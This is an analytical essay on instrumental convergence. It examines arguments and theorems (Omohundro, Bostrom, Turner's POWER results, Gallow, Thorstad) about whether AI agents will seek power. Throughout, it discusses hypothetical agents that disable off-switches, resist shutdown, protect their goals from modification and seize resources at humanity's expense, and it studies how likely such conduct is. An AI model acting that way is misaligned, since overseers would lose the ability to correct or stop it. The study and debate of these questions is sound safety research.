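# How likely are AI systems to seek power? Game-theoretic arguments and the evidence for them

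## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals share certain instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to a final goal. The usual candidates are staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Writers on AI risk often group these under the term "power", meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Instrumental convergence is one of the main reasons people give for expecting capable AI systems to resist human control even if nobody builds them to.

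The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot places no value on its own existence, but it cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on until it has delivered the coffee. It would have the same reason if its goal were to fetch tea or clean the floor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes this reason to the pursuit of the objective itself rather than a built-in survival instinct.

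The reasoning uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose delivered coffee is worth 10 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 9.5. Disabling the switch guarantees delivery and has an expected utility of 10, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables it. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technician notices the tampering and takes the robot out of service before it delivers the coffee. Tampering then has an expected utility of 9, so the robot leaves the switch alone, even though a disabled switch would still be useful to it.

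Much of the dispute over the example is about that downside. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy model in which the coffee robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance that the human will interfere, the best plan includes pressing the button. Tony Zador objected that humans retaliate, which makes pressing it dangerous. Russell answered that pressing it was optimal in his model. He was right, but the model assumes that pressing the button has no downside for the robot. Yann LeCun, another participant, made a different objection, that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived.

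### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He listed drives for a system to model and improve itself, make its goals explicit, act as a rational economic agent, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later grouped the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

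Omohundro's running example is a chess robot. It can't win games while unplugged, and it would win more with extra computing power and money for tutors. If winning at chess is all it values, nothing in its goals counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The danger comes from what the goal leaves out, so he proposes adding cooperative goals. His qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" makes the prediction depend on what designers do, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail.

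The philosopher Nick Bostrom paired convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. If this is true, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will share human values. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, however, and doesn't establish which goals real machines will have. If final goals can vary that freely, shared instrumental goals are one of the few bases left for predicting what machines will do.

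Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, names five of them: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible to others, and one with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Another of his examples answers LeCun's point about the delivered coffee. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and has made them, can still raise the probability that it succeeded by counting them again. It will keep acquiring resources for further checks as long as no other action has higher expected utility, which is the same condition as in the free button example.

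Both writers model agents as maximisers of expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defends this assumption by arguing that agents who violate it can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up resources and ending up no better off by their own standards. He argues that a self-improving system would find and remove such flaws in itself. Bostrom is less convinced by a parallel argument about incoherent beliefs, which a bookmaker can turn into guaranteed losses. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that declines to bet, has little to lose by staying incoherent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that optimisation must produce expected-utility maximisers, but adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field and doesn't restrict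 what the agent's final goals can be.

### From useful to likely

Bostrom's convergence thesis is that certain things would help agents achieve many different final goals in many different circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that this infers how agents will behave from what would be useful to them, and he thinks the inference is a bad one.

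The first half, the usefulness claim, is that power, survival and resources would help achieve most final goals. Few people dispute this for survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that if a goal requires an AI to keep operating for some time, shutting it down early necessarily makes the AI achieve less of it. For power, the claim can become true by definition. Gallow notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then it is of course useful, just as cost-free birthday candles are.

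The pursuit claim is that most capable agents will pursue power, survival and resources, given the risks and what they would have to give up. Gallow uses himself as a counterexample to inferring pursuit from usefulness. A billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. In the coffee example, usefulness is the half-point the robot gains from having the switch disabled. Whether the robot tries to disable it depends on whether the attempt would lose it less than half a point.

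Some people reply that the drawbacks would be trivial for a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human. Bostrom argues similarly that once self-replicating space probes exist, gathering more resources takes almost no effort, so even a slight use for them would justify it. Gallow answers the general reply by arguing that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. That seems right about drawbacks such as harm to people. It is less convincing about time, energy and the risk of failure, which get in the way of nearly any goal and which greater ability does tend to reduce. Still, Bostrom's argument is strongest for an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals. He concedes that the presence of other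 powerful agents may qualify his examples in ways nobody yet fully understands.

An agent may not pursue something that would serve many of its goals, even when it could get it easily. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The obstacle here is his other goals, whereas in the billionaire example it is the difficulty of getting something. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same point about survival. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, since the set may include respect for human preferences. To predict what the agent will do, we have to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each one.

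The disempowerment claim, which is stronger still, is that most capable agents will pursue power, survival and resources so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad separates this from ordinary pursuit because the two differ greatly in degree. Like many people, he hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, which most people wouldn't want even if they could have it. If an AI system delays a shutdown for ten minutes to finish a calculation, that is evidence for the pursuit claim, but the system may have no interest in controlling anyone.

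These objections show that an argument from usefulness to catastrophe needs further premises about costs, competing goals and degree. They do not show that those premises are false, and Tarsney describes both philosophers' arguments as primarily negative in this sense.

### How likely, and among which agents

"Likely" refers to several different claims in this literature. One is that power-seeking is possible, meaning that at least one agent would seek power in at least one situation. Russell's coffee model establishes this, but not how often agents would seek power.

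Gallow's test for convergence sets a weak, comparative standard. When an agent chooses among *n* acts, an act passes if its probability is greater than 1/*n*. With ten acts, 11 per cent is enough, even though the agent would still do something else about nine times in ten. "More likely than not" requires more than 50 per cent. The two standards are the same when there are only two options, so a result about two-way choices can look stronger than it would be with more options.

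"Highly probable" has no agreed threshold, though it ought to mean about 95 per cent. The strictest of Tarsney's grades of convergence requires probability 1. How high the probability must be depends on the purpose. A 5 per cent chance that a widely used system would try to take control would be alarming, but it would be a poor reason to call that the default outcome.

Any such number, such as "nine in ten agents would resist shutdown", also has no definite meaning until someone specifies which agents it covers. One option is to include agents with any conceivable goal. Gallow and Tarsney both draw an agent's goals at random from a space of this sort, and Tarsney does this to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. Alexander Turner and colleagues likewise count over possible goals in their power-seeking theorems. A counting argument then moves from "most possible goals favour this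 act" to "an agent will probably do it".

That step is justified only if real agents resemble a random draw from the possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, but he thinks it reasonable to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. A second candidate population is therefore the set of goals that training tends to produce. If nine-tenths of conceivable goals favour resisting shutdown but training mostly produces goals in the other tenth, nine-tenths is far too high as a forecast for trained systems. It could equally be too low if training favours ambitious, long-term goals.

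The third candidate is the set of systems that developers have already built, which researchers can observe rather than make assumptions about. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines successive versions of the language model OLMo-3, treats convergence as a thesis that holds under some conditions. It argues that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what the evidence has to show. Results about existing systems may not apply to next year's, which may be more capable and may have learned in a different way.

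### Behaviour that nobody wrote in

People who worry about power-seeking often call it emergent, meaning that optimisation or interaction produces it without anyone writing it in as a goal, not that it is sudden or mysterious. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while turned off, you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. This gives you a reason to protect yourself even though the goal is only about chess. Bostrom dislikes calling such tendencies "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

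The standard model for emergence through optimisation is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward in each state. The coffee robot's states might be "at the machine", "coffee delivered" and "off". A reward function assigns a number to each state, here 1 for "coffee delivered" and 0 for the others, and the agent aims to maximise the total over time. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "disable the switch first, then carry the cup". If that policy collects the most reward, a good enough search for policies will find it, even though the reward function includes nothing about a switch.

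Studying emergence through interaction calls for game theory. A game is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied, for instance, a robot can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

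Suppose two AI agents share a data centre with spare computing power. If both leave the spare capacity alone, each gets a payoff of 3. If one grabs it while the other waits, the grabber gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both grab, they obstruct each other and get 1 each. Grabbing gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab, which leaves both worse off than if they had both waited. This happens even though neither agent has dominance as a goal. The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone grabber got 2 instead of 4, both waiting would also be an equilibrium.

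## Counting goals: theorems on agents that move between states

Unlike the data-centre game, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), one of the earliest formal treatments of instrumental convergence, models a single agent and resources that nobody defends. The paper divides the world into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the strategy that makes the total highest. It values resources only because they let it do more things.

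Now suppose the agent's utility is the same whatever happens in one region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back the resources it uses and produces extra. Solar panels are their example, since they take energy to make and later return more. If a cheap lunch doesn't interfere with the agent's best strategy elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This result is weak because the extra resources might be useless. If the agent could use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them, a stronger theorem shows that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region a little, if the resources would gain it more utility elsewhere (say, 8 units) than the most it could lose in the region (say, 5).

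The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. A single resource-producing action is enough to satisfy the theorems. The stronger result, that an agent strips a region almost completely, comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region there is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or a burnt-out X. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. As long as there are enough 0s to convert elsewhere, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, the agent burns bits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 remains.

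All this assumes an agent that in effect knows how every action will turn out, values each region separately, and is not part of the world it acts on. The model includes other people only as something whose reactions the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that such an agent will trade with humans when it gains more from trade than from force, but they expect the trading to stop once the agent is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They think Earth would be worth stripping, partly because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The proofs don't depend on this estimate of the payoff.

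Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that we already knew an agent with no concern for humanity would treat people badly. He adds that somebody has to set the weight the agent in the Bit Universe gives to the region where people live, and designers could simply make it large. But a large weight makes the agent fill the region with 1s, which is good for the inhabitants only if they want 1s. Designers would have to get the content of the goal right as well as its weight. The model shows what an indifferent agent would do, but it doesn't estimate how often designers would fail or how likely an agent is to be indifferent.

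### Power as a number

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoid assuming a particular goal by counting over many. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process with finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that collects as much reward as possible. They measure how well placed it is in a state *s* with this formula:

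POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for the state s that the agent already occupies. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of waiting. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later. V∗(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect starting from s. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions, and the agent may follow a different best policy for each one. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

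Suppose a robot is in a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it can stay for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The robot picks the best of the three rooms, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4, so the hall has a POWER of 3/4. In the state "off", the robot can only stay off, so its POWER there is the average of a single draw, 1/2.

The measure can overstate an agent's power because it counts policies the agent may be unable to find. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They also define a version that counts only the policies an agent can find.

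POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only the reward function that gives 1 to "off" and 0 to every other state, "off" has the highest POWER. To say that shutdown generally means less power, Turner and colleagues need a claim that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution over reward functions.

### Relabelled options and shuffled rewards

The theorems rely on symmetries in the environment. Suppose a left-hand door leads down a corridor to one permanent room, and a right-hand door leads down a corridor to a choice of two. If we swap the names of the two corridors, and the name of the left-hand room with that of one of the right-hand rooms, the agent's only option on the left becomes identical to one of its options on the right. In the theorems' terms, the right side contains a copy of the left. An "option" here is a complete record of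 how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted, so the timing has to match as well as the destination.

The rewards can change places in the same way. Suppose the left-hand room gives a reward of 5 per step, the right-hand rooms give 3 and 1, and the corridors give nothing. The agent goes left, but if we swap the 5 and the 3, it goes right. Reassigning the same numbers to different states is called a permutation of the reward function. Every assignment that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so the permutations that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. There can be more that favour right, because some assignments favour it both before and after the swap, as happens when the 5 is in the right-hand room that the swap leaves unchanged.

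In these theorems, "most reward functions" means that, among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger side as favour the smaller. This alone guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour the larger side or are ties.

The first main theorem covers cases where the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another. The action with more options is then optimal for most reward functions and tends to lead to higher POWER. This is true at every discount rate, provided the agent can't reach the same states by another route. But the copies must match step by step, a condition that Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy.

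The second main theorem avoids that by covering only a perfectly patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state the agent stays in forever, or the loop it repeats forever. If one set of these final destinations contains a copy of another, and the two don't overlap with each other or with the remaining destinations, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

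The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the move to the state with less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time. POWER can disagree with a count of how often each move is best because it is an average, which also reflects how much reward is at stake.

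### Why shutdown loses

These models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, one that leads only to itself. A patient agent tends not to end up in any given resting place if there are others to choose from. It may still pass through an ordinary one, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without staying there forever. But it can't pass through "off", so it has to avoid "off" altogether if any other destination is better. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. Under most reward functions, it is optimal for a patient player not to walk straight into a ghost, because survival leaves thousands of possible outcomes and death leaves only one final screen.

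With a fourth door in the hall, leading to "off", the robot has four permanent end states: a workshop, a library, a greenhouse and shutdown. There are 24 permutations of the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 across these states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can then be arranged in six ways. A patient robot therefore chooses shutdown in a quarter of the permutations and goes to one of the rooms in the rest. With *n* other end states, the share for shutdown is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 10 per cent with nine others and 1 per cent with 99.

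The calculation treats shutdown like any other state, and the library also comes first in only six of the 24 orders. Shutdown comes first less often than the other three states combined because it is one state compared with three.

The result also depends on patience. Suppose the robot must choose between switching off at once and entering a hall that leads to the three rooms. At γ = 0, it compares only the reward for "off" with the reward for standing in the hall. If both come from the same distribution, it switches off half the time. The count also assumes that the four rewards differ. In this model, LeCun's objection corresponds to the case where a coffee robot gets no further reward in any end state after delivering the coffee. Every permutation of the rewards is then the same, and shutdown ties with the rooms.

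The 25 per cent is therefore the share of permutations of one set of rewards that put "off" at the top, with every permutation counting equally. It is also the probability that a patient agent would choose "off" if its rewards were drawn independently from a single distribution. It is not the probability that a particular robot would accept being switched off. If its developer wants books shelved and puts the library first, the robot will always avoid "off", whereas if the developer manages to put "off" first, it will always accept it. The share of permutations is 25 per cent in both cases. The figure also doesn't measure how hard an agent would resist, since avoiding shutdown carries no penalty in the example and nobody is there to stop the agent.

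Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went further and argued that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This is a full counting argument, but its step from "most" to "very probably" is not part of any theorem.

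### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that these results don't depend on optimal policies, which real systems rarely follow. It covers any decision rule that takes some parameters, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, shuffling the parameters makes it favour B instead. Suppose *n* different shuffles always do this and never produce the same parameters twice. Then, among the permutations of any parameter setting, those that make the rule favour B outnumber those that make it favour A by at least *n* to 1. A's share is therefore at most 1/(*n* + 1), the same figure as in the hall with its end states.

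In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is best in the other four. The theorem doesn't require the decision rule to be intelligent. It covers a rule that picks an outcome at random, and one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. It also covers a simple learner that tries out actions and then settles on the one with the best estimated reward. It doesn't cover a rule that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost, because changing that rule's parameters makes no difference.

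The paper's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player gathers treasure in a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach many more final screens by leaving the first room, because it can then end up in other rooms with other combinations of items. For a planner that always reaches the best final screen, the bound is roughly the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't. If 1,000 times as many screens required leaving, permutations that favour leaving would outnumber the rest by at least 1,000 to 1.

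Changing the rewards can only make a learning algorithm leave a room if it can find the way out. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for items, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room under any such reward, so it can't be retargeted to leave. A learner that can explore three more rooms might finish with a sword. If it instead stays behind for the key, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Go-Explore, which explores far more thoroughly, is probably even easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and conclude that agents will tend to seek power once reinforcement learning (training by reward) is good enough. They think the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't carry out power-seeking plans, even though most reward functions would already have favoured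 such plans.

This extension removes the objection that no system is a perfect optimiser, but it still counts parameter settings, and the result depends on what the parameters refer to. The player in Montezuma's Revenge starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If rewards attach to first actions, the count is at least 4 to 1 against climbing down. If every other action were fatal and rewards attached to later outcomes, most reward functions would favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirection towards outcomes more useful and more worrying than redirection towards actions, which seems right for systems that people employ to get things done.

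But if people can redirect a decision rule, they can also choose what it aims for. Developers might also want a system to accept shutdown whatever task they assign, and the theorem wouldn't apply to the system's choice about shutdown. Whether training can produce such a system is an empirical question. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later considered trained agents, and Turner came to doubt that maximising reward describes such agents well.

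### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the counting method on a case where it gives the opposite result. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does nothing there but count sheep. If there are three rooms outside and 97 places to settle in Dreamland, then 97 per cent of the permutations put a Dreamland state first. By the reasoning used to show that most agents avoid shutdown, most would therefore enter Dreamland.

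Thorstad thinks this is a problem for the theorems either way. If most agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because a capable agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and we can infer little from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

The essay *MDPs are not subjective* responds to a related worry, that someone could reverse the result by redescribing one state of a Markov decision process as a million states. It argues that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine what the states are, so they can't be redescribed at will. This argument doesn't apply to Thorstad's designers, who actually build the extra states.

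A better reply drops the assumption that each state can have its own unrelated reward. If rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are attached to items, two screens that show the same items earn the same reward. An agent with goals of this sort would treat all of Dreamland as a single outcome, because nothing it cares about varies there, while the world outside would still offer many different combinations. Dreamland would then offer fewer outcomes than the world outside, just as shutdown does. I think this saves the intuition behind the theorems, but the conclusion now depends on which features of the world real agents care about, and we can't learn that by counting states.

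### Whose values are they?

Permutations raise a further problem. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, so it shuts itself down. If shutdown and one of the rooms swapped values, the agent would go to that room instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with swapped values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them.

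He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with those values reversed would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. The permutations also don't represent the agent's own uncertainty about its reward. An agent that maximises expected reward has already taken that uncertainty into account, as Thorstad points out in the earlier paper.

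Defenders can say that the count reflects *our* ignorance of the reward function, since Turner and colleagues make the claim only for someone with no prior information about it. Developers know much less about what a training process will produce than Thorstad knows about his own values. But knowing little doesn't make every permutation equally likely, and even imperfect training is evidence about the result.

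The stronger reply doesn't need scrambled values or bad luck. A developer who rewards a robot for shelving books, and never thinks about shutdown, has already ranked being switched off below being in the library. The robot then has the same reason to stay on as the coffee robot. This seems a more realistic worry than a permutation of human morality, but it comes from what the reward leaves out, and the number of rival end states doesn't strengthen it.

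Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He notes that existing language models reproduce many human moral judgements. Turner had already partly answered this objection in the dissertation, arguing that a system may know exactly what people want and still not do it if its objective is something else. Thorstad grants that understanding and motivation are different, but he wants an argument that the motivation will be badly deficient. The theorems don't provide one, because they don't model how an agent acquires its values.

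### From staying on to taking over

Even a sound proof that agents avoid shutdown would not establish the disempowerment claim. The robot in the hall avoids "off" by settling in the library, where it doesn't interfere with anyone. Thorstad observes that an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales, since POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offer no proof and acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

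The most promising way to close the gap is to combine the two models. The people who can switch a machine off also live among resources it could use, so a machine that is indifferent to them has two reasons to act against them: to avoid being switched off and to take the resources. Whether it does so depends on what it would lose by trying, which depends partly on how the people respond. Neither model includes people who choose their response, so later work defines POWER for several players.

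## Random preferences in decision trees: what Gallow and Tarsney proved

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to agents that collect rewards as they move between states. Gallow and Tarsney study a broader class of agents, which can care about how an entire course of events turns out. Each describes a decision, draws the agent's preferences at random, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and asks which choices become more likely. But they draw the preferences differently, define power differently, and reach different conclusions about Bostrom's thesis.

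Gallow's agent assigns a number to each "world", a complete way history might go, to represent how much it values that world. These numbers are drawn at random, and Gallow puts three conditions on the draw. Every world has the same average value. A world's value is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. The values are also independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others.

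### Choosing once

Suppose a robot can disable its off switch or leave it alone. Gallow proves that if its preferences meet the three conditions, it is as likely to prefer disabling the switch as leaving it alone. The same is true of any two acts with different expected consequences. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of numbers that are each as likely to be above average as below it, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. In the earlier example, we could tell that the coffee robot had a reason to disable its switch because we already knew it wanted to deliver coffee.

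With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, even if each act has a 50 per cent chance of beating any other in a pairwise comparison. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, act B leads to another, and act C has an equal chance of leading to either of two further worlds. If the worlds' values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, A and B are each best about 34.8 per cent of the time and C about 30.4 per cent. C is best less often because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less often very high or very low than a single one.

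Gallow proves the general version for normally distributed values: an act becomes more likely to be best as it leaves less to chance. He measures this with the quantity

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs act A. It equals 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for the coin toss.

Gallow doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence may be less able to predict what it will choose afterwards. A plan to eliminate humanity may depend on how people respond, which could make its result less predictable than those of the alternatives.

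Another result is that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen. An act beats any one rival half the time, and beating one rival never makes it less likely to beat the next, so multiplying the halves for its *n*−1 rivals gives a lower bound. With three acts, the minimum is 25 per cent, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance. The minimum falls to 12.5 per cent with four acts and about 0.2 per cent with ten, which leaves room for a strong bias when there are many acts.

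This minimum and the bias against chance both depend on the assumption that a world includes the agent's own choice, so that two different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow calls these "grand world" decisions. He defends the assumption with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. He argues that we shouldn't assume in advance that the agent has no objection to the break.

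### Choices that lead to more choices

Agents pursue instrumental goals mostly to be in a better position later, so one-off decisions leave out much of what matters. Gallow considers a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are *k* prizes, the agent loses nothing by waiting, and it is equally certain of getting whichever prize it decides on. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the first with probability 1/*k* and otherwise waits. With ten prizes, the probability that it waits on the first day is 90%.

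Gallow finds the bias towards waiting under both main theories of how a rational agent makes a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and only one plan takes the first prize. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later and works backwards, so it compares the first prize with the best of the others.

Gallow's Russian roulette example shows that a bias towards leaving more choices open does not always favour survival, even though a dead agent has no more choices to make. The agent can stop, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most nine rounds. The agent then has ten plans: stop at once, play one round, play two, and so on up to nine. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, there is a 90 per cent chance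 that it plays the first round. An agent that plans to play all nine has about a 19 per cent chance of surviving.

The bias favours acts that might lead to more choices, whether or not the agent survives to make them. It works against safety in the example because the safe option ends the game. In most real situations, an agent that stays safe still has many choices to make, so the same bias would favour safety. The example refutes the claim that more choices always means more survival, but it doesn't show that gaining choices and surviving usually conflict.

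### Would the agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds more support for an agent keeping its desires than for any other item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*. It can keep its present desires or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will get whichever world it now prefers, "old desires and *a*" or "old desires and *b*". If it changes them, it will get "new desires and *a*". When the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, each has a one-in-three chance of being the highest, so the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

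Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. In one exception, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. The agent therefore best achieves its original goal by letting that goal change.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, make a more basic objection. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from giving up a goal, because in giving up a goal the agent doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It hasn't yet failed before the change, and afterward it has no instrumental reason to pursue a goal it no longer has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict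 that AI systems will abandon their goals.

In a LessWrong discussion, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides on the first day not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without the button. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when the failure comes. The critic responded that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, and that Marian neglects the means while she still has the goal.

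The dispute depends on how an agent evaluates its future. If Marian judges both days by her present goal, a blue wall might be worth 10 and an unpainted one 0, so she presses the button. If she judges the second day by whatever goal she has by then, she would do just as well with a goal of leaving the wall alone. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent of this second kind would want to give itself very easy goals.

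Gallow and Tarsney both use the first kind of evaluation, so the timing problem doesn't undermine their calculations. But it does show that a system could be rational in a weaker sense without protecting its goals. Rhys Southan accepted in the discussion that there might be other reasons to expect AI systems to preserve their goals, such as the way people build them. These reasons would need assumptions that the convergence thesis is supposed not to need.

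### Similar worlds

Gallow's third condition, that the values of different worlds are independent, drew the most criticism. A commenter on Gallow's public draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, argued that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one.

Technology and resources can attract an agent even when they don't give it more options, because the options they give may differ more from one another. Suppose an agent can either paint a wall in one of three nearly identical greys or first fetch better equipment, with no drawback, and then paint it red, blue or green. If the values it assigns to the six colours are independent, it fetches the equipment half the time. But if it values the three greys almost equally, they count as roughly one option against three, and it fetches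 the equipment about three-quarters of the time.

Another commenter on the draft proposed a larger version, in which an agent can either make a million small changes to the world or spend its first move improving its technology and then make changes ten times as large. The commenter accepted that any complete sequence of actions is as likely to be preferred as any other, but argued that nearly all the *best* sequences could still begin by improving technology. Similarly, in the wall example, the agent is as likely to prefer red to a given grey as the other way round, yet it usually does best by fetching the equipment.

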